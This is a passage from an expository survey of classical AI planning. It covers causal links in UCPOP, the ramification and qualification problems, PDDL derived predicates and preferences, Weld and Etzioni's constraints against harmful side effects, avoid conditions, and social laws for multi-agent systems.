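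| Clear(A) for A onto B | new step, C to the table | none |
| Clear(C) for C to the table | start | B onto C deletes Clear(C), so it must come after C to the table |
| the other five preconditions | start | none |

Both threatened causal links begin at the start, so the threatening step cannot come before the link and promotion is the only repair. The two repairs put the three moves in the right order. The planner has made ten causal links without taking back any action. Penberthy and Weld's program examined 12 partial plans and solved the anomaly in 0.69 seconds on an IBM workstation.

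The same algorithm deals with the charger in the box-pushing example, where the goal is to have the box at L2 and the robot back at L1. The planner might first try to link AtRobot(L1) directly from the start to the finish, since the robot starts at L1. The first push threatens this link and can't go before the start or after the finish, so the planner backtracks and adds a new step to supply AtRobot(L1), in which the robot returns to L1 after the last push.

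### Blocking an effect

Penberthy and Weld illustrate conditional effects with Edwin Pednault's briefcase example. A briefcase and a dictionary are at home, and a paycheck is in the briefcase. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase also moves everything in it, and the action's description includes this effect as a rule covering all objects.

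The paycheck is already at home, so UCPOP links At(paycheck, home) from the start to the finish. Moving the briefcase threatens this link, and reordering can't help because the link covers the whole plan. But moving the briefcase moves the paycheck only if the paycheck is inside. UCPOP therefore adds the goal that the paycheck is not in the briefcase before the move, and adds a step that takes it out. It also adds a step that puts the dictionary in. The finished plan allows these two steps in either order.

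Such a rule would also cover the cup on the box, since the description of pushing could include the movement of everything on top. The designer still has to add the rule to the description of every action that can move a box, including carrying it or tipping it over.

Chapman's intractability result does not prevent UCPOP from working, because UCPOP only has to add enough constraints to make a condition true, and never has to calculate whether it is true in an unfinished plan. The difficulty remains, since each way of dealing with a threat gives the planner another partial plan to explore, and Penberthy and Weld describe their algorithm as clearly exponential. On small problems, UCPOP did better than some had expected. It took 2.4 seconds to solve a variation of the anomaly that Drew McDermott had thought almost impossible for a planner that leaves its steps unordered.

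### Soundness and completeness

Penberthy and Weld proved that UCPOP is sound and complete. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is a solution. A plan whose steps are only partly ordered is a solution if, in every order the plan allows, each step's preconditions are true when the robot carries it out and the goals are true at the end. A planner is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists.

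The proof of soundness is by induction on passes through the cycle. At every stage, the plan will be a solution if the planner can satisfy the remaining open conditions. This is trivially true at the start, when the open conditions are just the goals, and Penberthy and Weld showed that each pass keeps it true. When no open conditions remain, the plan must therefore be a solution.

To prove completeness, they supposed that a known solution guides each of the planner's choices. They showed by induction on the number of steps that these choices lead to a plan that allows the solution's steps in their original order. A real planner has no such guide, so it needs a search method that will eventually try every choice. NOAH did not have one because it could not backtrack.

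TWEAK is complete, but it can run forever on a problem that has no solution. Chapman proved that any plan it returns is correct, and that if it reports failure or never stops, no solution exists. While it is still running, a user cannot tell whether it will eventually find a plan. Chapman showed that no improvement to the program could remove this uncertainty in general, because any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can be written as a planning problem for TWEAK. His proof needs an initial state with infinitely many facts, so it does not cover ordinary finite problems.

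Both properties are relative to the planner's model. Penberthy and Weld assume a complete description of the initial state, a fixed and finite set of objects, actions with predictable outcomes, and action descriptions that list every change the action makes. A sound planner's plan can therefore still fail if an action's description omits an effect.

### What causal links leave unprotected

Causal links do not stop the planner from dirtying the rug if the goal is only At(box, L2), even when the push onto M has Clean(rug) on its delete list. The planner achieves the goal with a push from M to L2. That push requires the box and the robot to be at M, and a push from L1 to M puts them there. The push from L1 requires both to be at L1, where they already are. Neither the goal nor either push requires Clean(rug), so no causal link protects it.

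This plan has five causal links, none of which is about the rug. A step counts as a threat only if it deletes the condition of some link, so the planner ignores the deletion of Clean(rug). The plan is correct, and the soundness proof applies to it. The planner would also let the robot break a vase or lock somebody out of the house if no step or goal depended on the vase or the door.

When a causal link does protect something people care about, the protection may not last. If a robot needs a clean table to fold the laundry, the link rules out putting a muddy box on the table before the folding is finished, but not afterwards.

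If the owner adds Clean(rug) to the goal, a link from the start to the finish can protect the rug throughout the plan. But if the robot can wash the rug, the planner may instead have it push the box across the rug and clean up later, because the goal requires only that the rug be clean at the end. By 1992 researchers had also developed goals that must hold throughout a plan, even if no step depends on them. Such a goal would rule out crossing the rug. The owner would still have to think of the vase, the door and everything else the robot might damage.

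## The ramification problem: predicting indirect effects, 1987 to 2005

A planner can protect a fact only from changes it predicts. STRIPS, TWEAK and UCPOP predicted changes from the action descriptions, but it is impractical to list every indirect effect there, such as the movement of the cup on the box. The alternative is to list only the direct effects of each action and derive the rest from general laws.

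The name "ramification problem" goes back to a 1987 Stanford thesis by J. J. Finger, who used the logical consequences of a goal, which he called ramifications, to narrow a planner's search. Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith took the word from the thesis a year later. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, notes that the thesis was not about the ramification problem, although people often claim it was.

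### State constraints and the nearest state

The first general laws that researchers tried were state constraints, which are formulas that hold in every possible state of the world. Ginsberg and Smith proposed that the state after an action should satisfy all the constraints and otherwise stay as close as possible to the state before it. Marianne Winslett published a closely related definition in the same year. In the form that McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, give it, a state S′ can follow from a state S if:

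1. S′ satisfies the action's direct effects and all the state constraints.
2. No other state that satisfies them differs from S in fewer fluents, where "fewer" means that its changes are a proper subset of the changes in S′.

A variant of the Yale shooting problem illustrates the definition. The victim is a turkey that may be walking, and the constraint is Walking → Alive. The only direct effect of the shot is that the turkey is no longer alive. A dead turkey that still walks would violate the constraint, so in the nearest permitted state the turkey is dead and has stopped walking. The modeler does not have to list "stops walking" as an effect of shooting, and the same constraint would also cover poisoning.

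### The suitcase

Fangzhen Lin's example is a suitcase with two latches that springs open as soon as both are up. The state constraint is

Up(1) ∧ Up(2) → Open.

At first latch 1 is down, latch 2 is up and the suitcase is closed. Then somebody raises latch 1. Four states have latch 1 up:

| State, with latch 1 up | Satisfies the constraint? | Changes | Nearest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| latch 2 up, closed | no | latch 1 | excluded |
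| latch 2 up, open | yes | latch 1, lid | yes |
| latch 2 down, closed | yes | latch 1, latch 2 | yes |
| latch 2 down, open | yes | latch 1, latch 2, lid | no |

Two states are nearest, because neither set of changes contains the other. In the first, the suitcase opens, and in the second, latch 2 drops by itself and the suitcase stays shut. A planner using this definition therefore cannot prove that raising the other latch opens the suitcase.

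The constraint is logically equivalent to Up(1) ∧ ¬Open → ¬Up(2), so anyone who sees a closed suitcase with latch 1 up can infer that latch 2 is down. But a closed lid does not pull a latch down. McCain and Turner (1997) observe in *Causal Theories of Action and Change* that a state constraint rules out some states without giving any information about causes. Ginsberg and Smith had noticed that their approach could make a switch change position for no reason, but they offered no remedy.

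In 1990 Lifschitz proposed dividing the fluents into two groups and assuming that only one group persists. The latches would belong to that group and the lid would not, so latch 2 would stay up and the suitcase would open. Thielscher objected that some fluents belong in both groups. In one of his electric circuits, switch 2 helps to control a lamp, so it ought to persist when the lamp changes. But closing switch 3 should turn on a relay that pulls switch 2 open. If switches 1 and 2 are both in the group that persists, a state in which switch 1 flips by itself is as near to the original state as the intended result is. A third group would solve the problem for this circuit, but a larger circuit might need more groups, and the designer would have to work out the indirect effects to assign the fluents to them.

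### Laws with a direction

By 1995 several researchers had concluded that the laws themselves must express what causes what. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, added a predicate to the situation calculus. Caused(p, v, s) means that something, left unspecified, causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The suitcase then needs these laws:

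- After somebody raises latch 1, Caused(Up(1), true, s) holds.
- Up(1, s) ∧ Up(2, s) → Caused(Open, true, s).
- If something causes a fluent to have a value, the fluent has that value.
- If nothing causes a fluent to have a value after an action, the fluent keeps its previous value.

The program can use the last law only if it can determine when nothing causes a change. Lin therefore used circumscription to keep the set of causes as small as the laws about direct and indirect effects allow. When somebody raises latch 1, no law gives a cause for latch 2 to change, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, so the second law supplies a cause for Open, and the suitcase opens.

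The order of these operations matters. If the program minimized causes and applied persistence at the same time, it could introduce a spurious cause for latch 2 to drop. That outcome would have two causes, one for each latch, and the intended outcome also has two, one for latch 1 and one for the lid. Neither set of causes contains the other, so minimization could not choose between them, as in the Yale shooting problem.

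McCain and Turner did without the extra predicate. They wrote a causal law as a rule of inference that works in one direction only:

Up(1) ∧ Up(2) ⇒ Open.

From two raised latches, a program may derive that the suitcase is open. It may not reason backward from a closed suitcase to a lowered latch. A state S′ can follow from S if it satisfies the equation

S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢c L}.

Here L stands for any fluent or its negation, E is the set of direct effects, and ⊢c means "allows a program to derive, using logic and the causal rules". To test a candidate S′, the program takes the facts that S′ shares with S, which need no explanation because they have not changed. It adds the direct effects and derives everything it can. The candidate passes if the result is exactly S′, so every change in it has a cause. For the suitcase, the only direct effect is Up(1):

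| Candidate, with latch 1 up | Unchanged facts | What the program derives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| latch 2 up, open | latch 2 up | latch 1 up, latch 2 up, open | passes |
| latch 2 down, closed | closed | latch 1 up, closed | fails: nothing lowers latch 2 |
| latch 2 up, closed | latch 2 up, closed | both open and closed | fails: contradiction |
| latch 2 down, open | none | latch 1 up | fails: nothing lowers latch 2 or opens the lid |

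McCain and Turner also proved that if the laws enter the equation as ordinary constraints instead of one-way rules, its solutions are exactly Winslett's nearest states. In the second row of the table, for example, "latch 1 up" and "closed" would together imply that latch 2 is down, so the candidate would satisfy the equation.

A program that uses one-way rules can still predict the wrong effects if it accepts every nearest state. Gerhard Brewka and Joachim Hertzberg combined one-way rules with nearest states in 1993, and McCain and Turner later tested their method on an action that puts either water or wine on the table in a house that has no wine. The causal rule is that if there is no wine in the house, there is none on the table. McCain and Turner's equation allows only water. Brewka and Hertzberg's method also allows a state in which the wine is on the table and the house has acquired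 some, even though serving wine does not cause the house to have any.

### Applying causes one at a time

Thielscher computed indirect effects one at a time, using causal relationships of the form "ε causes ρ if Φ", where ε and ρ are single changes and Φ is a condition. His method starts with the state that the direct effects produce, even if that state violates a constraint, and keeps a list of the effects so far. It may apply a relationship if ε is on the list, Φ is true and ρ is not yet true. It then makes ρ true and adds it to the list. Any state it reaches that satisfies all the constraints is a possible result of the action.

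For the suitcase there are two relationships:

- Up(1) causes Open if Up(2).
- Up(2) causes Open if Up(1).

Raising latch 1 puts Up(1) on the list of effects and gives the intermediate state {Up(1), Up(2), ¬Open}, which violates the constraint. The program can apply the relationship that begins with Up(1), because latch 2 is up and the suitcase is closed. This opens the suitcase, giving the state {Up(1), Up(2), Open}, and adds Open to the list. The constraint now holds, and no other relationship applies.

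The list of effects is necessary because the same intermediate state can require different repairs. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they cannot both be closed. Closing either switch while the other is closed produces the same impossible state. Without the list, the program could not determine which switch should spring open.

Thielscher's program generates the relationships from the state constraints and a list of which fluents can directly influence which others, so the designer doesn't have to write them by hand. The suitcase violates its constraint only if both latches are up and the lid is closed. Any one of these three facts may be the new one, and changing either of the other two would repair the violation, so there are six candidate relationships. One of them, "Up(1) causes ¬Up(2) if ¬Open", makes the second latch mysteriously drop when the first goes up. If the designer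 specifies only that each latch can influence the lid, the program keeps the two relationships above and discards the other four.

Thielscher calculated the saving for a switch that belongs to n separate circuits, each with a lamp and a second switch of its own. Describing the effects of flipping the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ action laws, one for each combination of switch positions, but only 4n causal relationships. For ten circuits, that is 2,048 laws against 40 relationships. The comparison is somewhat unfair to planners like UCPOP, whose conditional effects could cover each lamp separately and avoid the exponential growth. But if another lamp were added, the designer would have to revise every action that can flip the switch, whereas existing causal relationships would stay the same.

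### A flash of light

All three causal accounts predict that the suitcase opens. They differ on a circuit in which an effect appears briefly and then vanishes. Closing switch 1 completes a lamp's circuit, but it also activates a relay, which opens switch 2 and turns the lamp off again. A light detector near the lamp stays on once it has registered any light. The lamp is certainly off at the end, but the detector may or may not have registered a flash.

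Thielscher's method gives both outcomes. In one sequence, switch 1 activates the relay and the relay opens switch 2. All the constraints hold at that point, and the detector is still off. The other sequence is longer:

1. Switch 1 turns on the lamp.
2. The lamp triggers the detector.
3. Switch 1 activates the relay.
4. The relay opens switch 2.
5. Switch 2 turns off the lamp.

McCain and Turner's equation rejects the outcome with the triggered detector because it allows only facts of the final state as causes, and the lamp is off in that state. Thielscher expected Lin's approach to reject this outcome too, because it also relies on minimal change. Both approaches would therefore predict that the detector stays off, which he considered too optimistic. If the detector belongs to a burglar alarm, a plan based on this prediction would not need to include disconnecting the alarm first.

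A designer could represent the flash in the other accounts by splitting the event into two steps, with the lamp on after the first. But Thielscher's guideline, which he calls informal, is that one step should cover everything that happens until somebody can act again, and nobody could act during such a flash. His causal relationships contain no timing, however, so his program would predict a possible flash even if the relay always opened switch 2 before the lamp could light.

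He proved that his method finds every state that McCain and Turner's equation accepts, provided that no rule has "or" in its conclusion. The flash shows that the converse is false. Neither method handles every case. In *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects in some causal approaches* (2004), Herzig and Varzinczak examined actions that have both partly uncertain outcomes and indirect effects. They found that the main approaches that attach causes to fluents all failed on such actions, and argued for a notion of causality that also refers to the action.

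### When a law blocks the action

Suppose now that the suitcase is open, both latches are up, and a robot tries to close the lid. The direct effect is ¬Open, which conflicts with the constraint. Under Winslett's definition, one of the latches drops, but the definition doesn't determine which. McCain and Turner's equation has no solution, because no rule lets a closed lid lower a latch. Thielscher's program finds no relationship to apply and stops at a state that violates the constraint. On both causal accounts, the robot cannot close the suitcase while both latches are up.

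The law that makes the suitcase open also implies a precondition for closing it, which nobody wrote down. Researchers call such a precondition a qualification. In McCain and Turner's theory, an agent cannot perform an action that implies a change the action does not cause. Similarly, the rule that a dead turkey doesn't walk means that a walking turkey stops when somebody shoots it, and that nobody can coax a dead turkey into walking.

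Logic alone does not determine which role a constraint should have. McCain and Turner borrow a case from Lin and Reiter in which an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. Block 2 is yellow, and somebody wants to paint block 1 yellow. If the designer writes

True ⇒ ¬(Yellow(1) ∧ Yellow(2)),

painting block 1 makes block 2 lose its colour. If the designer writes

Yellow(1) ∧ Yellow(2) ⇒ False,

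nobody can paint block 1 while block 2 is yellow. Both rules exclude the same state, but only the second one fits a decree.

Sometimes a constraint should produce an indirect effect when one of its facts changes but prevent the action when another does. In Thielscher's example, opening a trapdoor kills a turkey standing on it, but the turkey is too wary to be lured onto a trapdoor that is already open. He represents this with a single relationship, in which the trapdoor's opening causes death if the turkey is on it, and omits the one in which the turkey's arrival causes death if the trapdoor is open. McCain and Turner's rule has only one form for both events: a turkey on an open trapdoor is dead. If the only direct effect of luring is the turkey's new position, the rule predicts that the turkey moves onto the open trapdoor and dies. Lin's notation can distinguish the two events, because a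 law can require that something has just caused the trapdoor to be open.

These methods find only the obstacles that follow from the constraints, so they don't solve the wider qualification problem. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, be unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can think of further requirements.

Thielscher's *Causality and the Qualification Problem* showed that minimizing the number of failed actions over a whole story is inadequate, using a counterexample like the following. Suppose that a robot locks the wheels of a cart and then pushes it. Either the push fails because the wheels are locked, or the lock was broken and the push succeeds. Each outcome involves one failure, so minimizing failures does not favor the first. Thielscher instead treated whether an action can succeed as another fluent, which earlier actions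 can change. This favors the first outcome, because locking the wheels causes the push to fail and nothing causes the lock to be broken.

### Derived predicates in PDDL

Planning programs mostly used a more modest solution. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for describing planning problems. Its first version, in 1998, had axioms for deriving some facts from others. A 2003 revision dropped them because their meaning was unclear, and a 2004 revision restored them in a simpler form called derived predicates.

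Actions may change only the basic predicates. Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel explain that a planner infers derived facts from the basic facts in the current state, and treats any derived fact it cannot infer as false. STRIPS similarly separated primitive facts from derived ones, but it used a record of what each derived fact depended on to decide which to delete, whereas this planner recomputes them.

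Derived predicates can solve the problem of the cup on the box if the designer stores what the cup stands on instead of the cup's position. Let At(x, p) mean that x stands directly on the floor at square p. Two axioms then define where everything is:

- Located(x, p) if At(x, p).
- Located(x, p) if On(x, y) and Located(y, p).

Pushing the box to M changes only At(box, M) and the robot's position. The planner infers that the box and the cup are both located at M. If the cup stands on a tray on the box, the planner applies the second axiom twice. The same two axioms also work for carrying the box, and the designer never has to revise the definition of the push.

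The rug is harder to model this way, because derived predicates suit facts that depend entirely on the present state. Suppose the designer defines Dirty(rug) as true if the box is at M. The rug becomes dirty when the robot pushes the box onto it, but once the robot pushes the box on to L2, the planner can no longer infer that the rug is dirty, and it counts as clean again. With McCain and Turner's rule At(box, M) ⇒ ¬Clean(rug), the rug would stay dirty after the box had gone. To get that result in PDDL, the designer has to list the dirtying of the rug as an effect of each action that can move the box onto it.

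Some researchers thought it better to compile derived predicates away than to have planners support them directly. This means rewriting the problem with ordinary actions and conditions so that any planner can solve it. Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel proved in *In Defense of PDDL Axioms* (conference version 2003, journal version 2005) that such a compilation is impossible in general if the domain description and the plans may grow only polynomially, that is, to no more than some fixed power of their original size. Axioms allow a planner to make a long chain of inferences between one action and the next. Without them, the plan needs extra steps to make those inferences, or the description has to contain the results in advance.

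The proof concerns the worst case, and many problems compile without such growth. In a room with one box and one cup, for example, the two axioms for the cup would be easy to replace. But Thiébaux and colleagues also found in experiments that planners benefited from handling axioms internally.

A designer can write one causal rule for muddy boxes making rugs dirty and have it apply to pushing, carrying and dropping, but must first realize that this happens. Thielscher remarks in a footnote that a program cannot derive an indirect effect if nothing in its description of the domain suggests it. His generator produces relationships only between fluents that the designer has marked as influencing each other, and the other methods require the designer to write the causal law itself.

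## Telling a planner what it must not disturb, since 1994

A planner that predicts every effect of its actions, direct and indirect, still needs instructions about which effects to avoid. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni (1994) worked out how to give it such instructions. The title refers to the law in Isaac Asimov's fiction that a robot may not injure a human being, even when someone orders it to. Weld and Etzioni adapted the threat detection in UCPOP, a planner Weld had helped write two years earlier, so that it protects things that no step of the plan needs.

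"The First Law of Robotics" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) opens with two examples. In the first, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In the second, a softbot, a program that acts by issuing commands on a computer, is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting the only copies of some LaTeX documents.

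Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function that ranks all the states of the world. They decided against it because the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case would have to compare every plan. They also considered simple reactive agents, which engineers make safe by hand, but the engineers would have to repeat the work for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. They settled on two narrow kinds of constraint that a planner can check quickly.

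### Constraints that override the goal

The first is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical formula. Let W₀ be the initial state and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of the plan's n actions. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of putting particular objects in place of the variables in C,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ,

where ⊨ means that the formula on the right is true in the state on the left. Whatever was true at the start must therefore still be true after every step.

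The constraint dont-disturb(C) does not require the agent to make C true. If C specifies that all the files of a user called Gore are protected from other readers, and one of them was readable from the start, the agent may leave that file as it is. If a rug is already dirty, a robot with Clean(rug) among its goals has to wash it, and a robot whose goal is to have the rug clean throughout the plan has already failed. A robot with the constraint dont-disturb(Clean(rug)) can leave the rug dirty and move the box.

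Dont-disturb constraints never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Together, "don't disturb an open door" and "don't disturb a closed door" mean "leave the doors alone". By contrast, no procedure can always determine whether a set of ordinary constraints on behaviour over time is consistent.

These constraints take priority over the user's orders. If the softbot can free disk space only by deleting valuable documents, it should refuse.

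### Deleting paper.tex

Weld and Etzioni protect files that have no backup with the constraint

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)).

The constraint covers every f that is on tape or exists as a file at the start, and requires that at least one of the two remain true. Before adding any action, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. The comparison returns "false" if they can't conflict, "true" if they always do, and otherwise the condition under which they do. If the planner considers the command "rm paper.tex", the effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file. The comparison returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which means that the deletion would violate the constraint if the document is not on tape.

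The planner then has to choose one of four responses:

| Response | When it is available | For paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow: ignore the conflict | the effect was already true in the initial state | no, because paper.tex existed at the start |
| Confront: prevent the effect | the effect depends on a condition that the planner can make false | no, because the command always deletes the file |
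| Evade: make the effect harmless | the constraint can stay true in some other way | yes, by archiving the document |
| Refuse: leave the action out and backtrack | always | yes |

UCPOP used confronting when it took the paycheck out of the briefcase to keep it at home. To evade, the planner regresses the goal of having the document on tape through the deletion. Deleting a file doesn't affect the tape, so the document must be on tape before the deletion, and the planner adds that as a new subgoal. The resulting plan archives paper.tex and then deletes it. Disavowing would apply to a temporary file that the softbot created during the plan, because that file did not exist at the start either.

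The check takes little computation: for an action with e effects and a constraint with c basic conditions, the time is proportional to e × c, so five effects and two conditions need about ten comparisons. Weld and Etzioni found it harder to estimate how many partial plans the planner would have to examine. Refusing an action removes some possibilities, but the planner may then have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and it may never stop if none exists.

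### Cleaning up afterwards

A softbot that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, and a constraint that forbids this even for a moment would be too strict. The second kind of constraint, restore(C), therefore applies only to the final state. For a goal G, the requirement is

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

Under the last part, the agent doesn't have to restore C if the goal itself requires C to be false. The agent can also violate a restore constraint whenever it can't satisfy both the constraint and the goal, so the order of priority is dont-disturb, then the goal, then restore.

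The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then goes through the plan's actions and adds a clean-up goal for each protected fact they have undone. With restore(compressed(f)), it adds a step at the end to compress the mail files again. Cleaning up can make a further mess, for example when wiping a countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner checks the new steps too. If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

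The planner may therefore miss a tidy plan. Suppose the owner of the rug writes restore(Clean(rug)), and the robot can't wash rugs. In the first phase the planner may choose the two pushes across the rug. In the second it finds no way to clean the rug and leaves it dirty, although the four-push route would have satisfied both the goal and the constraint. Going back to change the first phase would fix this, but the planner might have to search through every way of achieving the goal. Weld and Etzioni say the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, though they give no figures. They think tidying is often easy because people have made most actions in kitchens and on computers reversible.

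### Who writes the constraints

In all these examples, a person told the agent what to protect. The softbot won't delete unarchived documents, but it may fill the tape that somebody needed for tonight's backup. Variables help, since one constraint covers every file on the disk, including files its writer doesn't know about, but the writer still has to realize that files need protecting.

A possible reply is to protect everything by default. Dont-disturb constraints allow this, because they remain consistent even when they forbid every change to every fluent. In the small room, however, the robot's first push moves both the box and the robot, whichever route it takes. Both changes violate the constraints, which override the goal, so the robot does not move the box at all.

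The designer could exempt the positions of the box and the robot, so that only the rug is protected and the planner correctly goes around it. But somebody then has to list everything that may change, which is a long list for a robot that cooks dinner. The advantage is that a forgotten exemption only makes the robot refuse a harmless plan, which its owner will notice, whereas a forgotten constraint lets it do damage.

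Some permitted changes also need a limit. Weld and Etzioni pointed out that making an omelet requires breaking eggs, but the number broken still matters. They suggested a further constraint to minimize the use of a resource, but the planner might have to examine every plan to satisfy it.

Their method also relies on UCPOP's assumptions, and they banned general laws from the model to avoid the ramification problem. The agent avoids only harm that it would itself cause. They considered extending the constraints to harm that people do to themselves, but expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying and feared it might neglect useful work to look for dangers it could prevent.

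### Constraints and preferences in PDDL3

Planning researchers later added constraints on the course of a plan to PDDL, their standard language. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, described the version for that year's International Planning Competition. A trajectory constraint applies to the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. The constraint (always φ) means that φ is true in every state, (sometime φ) in at least one, and (at-most-once φ) during at most one unbroken stretch of states. Other operators express deadlines and the order of events. A designer can attach such constraints to one problem or to all the problems in a domain. Gerevini and Long had the second use in mind for safety conditions, which are physically possible to break but which every valid plan must respect.

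One of their examples is that a fragile block can never have anything on top of it:

(always (forall (?b - block) (implies (fragile ?b) (clear ?b)))).

The constraint also applies to the initial state, so if one fragile block has something on it at the start, no plan is valid, even one that removes the object immediately. A dont-disturb constraint with the same formula would exempt that block and still protect the others.

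These constraints describe states, so a rule against ever using a certain tool needs a fluent that records the tool's use. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2023) applies the same operators to actions.

PDDL3 also has preferences, which a plan may violate. Each violated preference adds its weight to a total that the planner minimizes, and the total can include other terms, such as the number of pushes. Suppose each push adds 1, and the owner prefers the rug to be clean throughout, with weight w. Crossing the rug takes two pushes, for a total of 2 + w, and going around takes four, for a total of 4, so the planner goes around if w is greater than 2. Weld and Etzioni's fixed order of priority cannot express this trade-off.

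Sometimes the designer wants a preference to take priority over time at any length. The weight would then have to exceed any possible delay, which may be impossible to calculate. Gerevini and Long's solution is to minimize

(number of violations) + 1 − 1/(total time).

For times of at least one unit, the part of the score that depends on time is less than 1, so saving time can never make up for a violation. If each push takes one unit, crossing the rug scores 1.5 and going around scores 0.75.

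Weights also allow a gentler form of protection by default. For each fluent true at the start, the designer can add a preference, with the same weight w, that it be true at the end. If pushing is the robot's only action, crossing the rug in the small room violates all three preferences, at a cost of 2 + 3w. Going around violates only the two about the positions of the box and the robot, at a cost of 4 + 2w. The planner again goes around if w is greater than 2, and the designer doesn't have to name the rug or exempt anything.

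Equal weights are a problem when changes differ in importance. The planner will break one vase to avoid leaving two chairs out of place, unless someone decides that vases matter more than chairs and weights them accordingly. How the designer groups the preferences also matters. A single preference that all ten vases stay intact carries the same penalty whether the robot breaks one or ten, so after the first vase breaks, the penalty no longer protects the rest. Gerevini and Long note the same difference between one preference that every tourist visit Paris and a separate preference for each tourist. Default protection also covers only the fluents in the model.

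### Recognizing when harm has become unavoidable

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest hard constraint, an "avoid condition", which is a formula φ that must be false in every state of the plan. One way to enforce it is to make "φ is false" a precondition of every action and part of the goal. Another is to search forward from the initial state and discard any state in which φ is true.

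A planner can waste a lot of time this way exploring permitted states from which no permitted plan reaches the goal. Suppose the robot pushes the box into an alcove whose only exit leads across the rug. The rug is still clean, so the state is permitted, but the robot can no longer deliver the box without dirtying the rug. Steinmetz and colleagues call a set of such states a trap. Any goal state in a trap satisfies φ, and every way out of the trap begins or ends in a state that satisfies φ. The planner can discard the whole set as soon as it recognizes it. Their program computes some traps before the search and learns others from dead ends it meets during the search. They also tried grouping similar states and checking whether every route from a group to the goal passes through a group in which φ is always true.

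They compared the methods on ten families of planning problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems for which a planner found any permitted plan or proved that none existed.

| Method | Plan found (573 solvable problems) | Proved impossible (290 unsolvable problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the condition to every action | 43 | 37 |
| Track the condition with extra variables and actions | 93 | 40 |
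| Define the condition as a derived predicate | 152 | 65 |
| Discard forbidden states during search | 271 | 83 |
| Discard forbidden states and traps | 279 | 139 |

Discarding the forbidden states provides almost all the benefit when the task is to find a plan. Traps help mainly when no permitted plan exists, although the unsolvable problems favor them, because Steinmetz and colleagues built those problems around their avoid conditions. Proving that no permitted plan exists is still useful, because an agent that should refuse a harmful order must first establish that there is no harmless way to carry it out. Weld and Etzioni's planner might run forever trying to establish this.

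Steinmetz and colleagues mostly had in mind a person writing the avoid condition. They suggest that a program could instead derive it from a prior analysis of which states are dangerous, but somebody would still have to define what makes a state dangerous.

### Social laws

When several agents share a space, one of them can spoil another's plan by leaving something in the way or taking a tool. A social law restricts in advance what each agent may do, so that they don't have to negotiate each time they meet. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, give the example of robots moving along marked paths. If they all keep to the right, none will collide head-on. Each programmer gives up some plans and in return can rely on everyone else's robots to follow the law.

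A law that is too strict prevents collisions but makes the robots nearly useless. Shoham and Tennenholtz describe a law that makes every robot on an n × n grid follow the same winding circuit through all the squares. The robots never collide, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot may need 9,999 moves to reach the square just behind it. Their second law lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with alternating directions and first-come, first-served junctions, and sets a fixed pattern of movement and waiting inside each block. It requires robots that can sense their immediate neighbours and a grid that is large compared with the number of robots. On a large grid, a trip of n moves then takes at most about three times as long as it would for a robot alone.

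In their general model, a social law is a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and a condition under which agents may not take it. A good law lets every agent get from any important state to any other, no matter what the other agents legally do. Finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

In *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017) showed how an ordinary planner can check a law that a person has proposed. In their example, technicians share tools to repair machines, and the law requires them to return each tool to the toolbox. To express this, the designer removes every action that puts a tool down elsewhere and adds "holding nothing" to each technician's goal. The second change has much the same effect as a restore constraint. If a tool is missing, the technicians wait for it.

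The check turns the search for a flaw into a planning problem. The planner looks for a plan for each technician that would work if that technician were alone, and for an order of the combined steps in which something goes wrong. It keeps one copy of the facts for each technician that ignores the others, and another copy for what really happens. Here it finds that the first technician can take tool A and the second tool B, after which each waits forever for the other's tool. Limiting everyone to one tool at a time removes this deadlock. If the planner proves that no such plans and order exist, the law is robust. *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings* extends the check to quantities.

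In *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020) had a program write the law. It starts with no prohibitions and runs the check. If the check finds a sequence of steps that leads to a conflict, any robust law must forbid at least one of those steps, so the program tries forbidding each in turn and checks again. In a problem with 800 actions and a conflict of 30 steps, it has at most 30 prohibitions to try next instead of 800. It abandons any set of prohibitions that prevents an agent from reaching its goal. If some set of prohibitions makes the agents' plans compatible, the program will eventually find one.

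The program works out which tools, doorways or junctions the agents must keep free, using the goals and actions that the designers supply for every agent. The resulting law would stop a technician from walking off with a tool that a colleague needs, but not from tracking mud across the floor if none of the listed goals requires a clean floor. It also wouldn't protect a cleaner whom the designers left out of the model.

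## Side effects caused by incomplete or simplified models, 2016 to 2020

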